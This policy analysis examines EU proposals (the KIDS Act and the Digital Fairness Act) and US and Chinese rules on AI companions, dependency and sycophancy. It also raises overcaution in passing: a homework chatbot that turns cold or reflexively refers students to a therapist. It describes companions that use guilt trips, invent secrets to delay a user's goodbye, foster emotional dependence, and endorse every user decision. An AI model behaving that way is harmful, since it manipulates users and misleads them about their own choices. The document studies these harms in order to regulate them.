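The European Commission proposed two further laws in autumn 2026. Neither is in force, and the European Parliament and member states can still change both. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

The KIDS Act, proposed on 17 September, would cover companions and general chatbots that minors can use. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) explains that providers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would also have to assess the risks before launch, and all but the smallest firms would have to keep monitoring them afterwards.

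Roeingh points out that the boundary is very unclear. A companion might remember that a child was lonely, tell the child it missed them, and invite them back to talk. None of these looks harmful alone, but together they might teach the child to rely on the companion instead of other people. A short test before launch would probably miss this, because attachment can grow over weeks, as it did in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

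The proposal would also stop companions from reusing what a minor had told them in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. This could weaken attachment and keep one-sided complaints from accumulating. But it would also make it much harder for companions to remind minors of their own goals, which is one of the most respectful forms of challenge. If a 16-year-old asked in March for help to keep revising until June, for example, the companion could not bring up that request in later conversations.

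The second proposal, the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), appeared on 11 November and would cover adults too. It would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the ban would apply to every trader with an online interface, while a similar existing ban applies only to online platforms. The Commission could fine companies up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover. The law would apply 12 months after entering into force.

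The proposal's definition of a "transactional decision" could matter a lot for companions. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that it includes continuing to use a service. A company that used a guilt trip to stop someone from logging off could therefore distort a protected decision even if the user bought nothing. The Commission could also add to a list of banned interface designs without passing a new law, so it could respond fairly quickly to new tactics for keeping users from logging off. Courts might still have to decide whether a chatbot's words are part of its interface.

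The same definition would do less to prevent bad advice. Resigning from a job isn't a decision about the companion or anything else the company sells, so praise such as "It takes guts to walk away" would probably fall outside the ban unless the company used it to keep the user talking.

The European Commission wants to let users switch off addictive design features such as endless scrolling, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026) reports that a draft seen by journalists days earlier also covered AI that prolongs conversations by simulating relationships.

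### What the duties reach

| What the duty concerns | Examples in force | Proposed or abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users that they are talking to AI | California, New York | – |
| Crisis procedures | California, New York | – |
| Protection of minors | California, China | EU KIDS Act |
| Fostering dependence | EU AI Act, if manipulation causes significant harm | EU KIDS Act, Digital Fairness Act |
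| What the system is designed or trained for | No direct rule in California, New York or the EU | China's 2025 draft, California's vetoed AB 1064 |

The duties in the first two rows are the easiest to enforce but have little effect on the balance of encouragement and challenge. Telling people they are talking to AI doesn't protect their judgement much, since warning labels didn't change a sycophantic chatbot's influence in the follow-up to Cheng's experiments. Crisis procedures cover the moments when a companion should offer support and human help, but not the much more common ones when it has to decide whether to object to a plan.

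Rules on dependence could make companions less clingy without making them less agreeable. A company could comply by removing guilt trips and claims of affection, and still train a polite, formal companion that endorses every user's decision to quit a job.

California came closest to regulating sycophancy itself. In 2025 its legislature passed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children a companion that could foreseeably prioritize validating their beliefs or desires over factual accuracy or their safety. The bill also covered companions that prioritize engagement over safeguards. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on the day he signed SB 243, arguing that such broad restrictions could amount to a ban on minors using these products.

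### Should the law regulate engagement?

The first argument for regulation is that users can do little to protect themselves. They struggle to recognise affirmation as bias, they can't see what a company trained its companion for, and most never change the default settings. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that the Commission's proposal still leaves too much of the work to users. An off switch for an addictive feature protects only people who find it and want to use it.

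Competition makes voluntary restraint harder, because a company that stops its companion from pleading with departing users may lose some of them to a rival that doesn't. A law would bind both companies. The European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, calls for limits on advertising in AI products that people use for emotional support, and a duty of care for the companies that run them. Its paper *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* also warns that existing rules are hard to enforce because much of the harm happens in private conversations. It adds that testing a chatbot in a clinical setting could legally make it a medical device, which discourages the research that regulators need.

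The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, opposes rules like these, arguing that there is no clinical evidence that the features the Commission calls addictive cause addiction. ITIF (2026) also argues that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could include books and television. The experiments on companions give the objection about evidence some support, since relationship-seeking AI made people more attached but had no detectable effect on their emotional health over a month.

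The objection is weaker against rules on manipulation, which don't depend on anyone being addicted. A companion that invents a secret to delay a user's goodbye is deceiving them even if they never become addicted.

Time limits would be a poor substitute for a definition. Sessions of equal length can do people very different amounts of good, as in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, but a legal cap on their length would treat them alike. It would also interrupt a lonely person who was getting real comfort, and it wouldn't stop a companion from giving terrible advice in two minutes.

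Deciding which products to cover is difficult too. A law limited to products sold as companions misses most of the people who use AI for emotional support. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) concludes that separating "AI companions" from chatbots that people use for companionship isn't meaningful for policy. But a law that covers every chatbot imposes the same duties on a homework helper, and a nervous company might make it cold or have it recommend a therapist whenever a student complains.

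In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), ITIF prefers giving parents better controls to imposing the same restrictions on every family. It praises a bill by US senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz for letting parents customise their children's chatbots, though it considers the bill flawed. Parental controls respect differences between families, but do nothing for adults or for children whose parents don't use them.

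In the United States, the most serious legal objection concerns free speech. If a state ordered companions to question every plan to resign, officials would be deciding what millions of people hear about their own lives. The law firm Nelson Mullins reports that an executive order of December 2025 set up a federal task force to challenge state AI laws, partly on First Amendment grounds. Courts have barely begun to decide how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's replies. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that Character.AI's output was speech. The parties later settled.

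A law is easier to defend if it regulates how a company makes decisions rather than the wording of replies. It could forbid using return visits as a training signal, or require companies to test new versions for effects on wellbeing and record why they launched them. A duty of loyalty would work similarly. Companies could still argue that choosing a training objective is an editorial decision, like a newspaper's choice of what to print. Officials wouldn't have to decide whether anyone should quit their job, but they would need access to training records and test results, which none of the companion laws in California or New York gives them.
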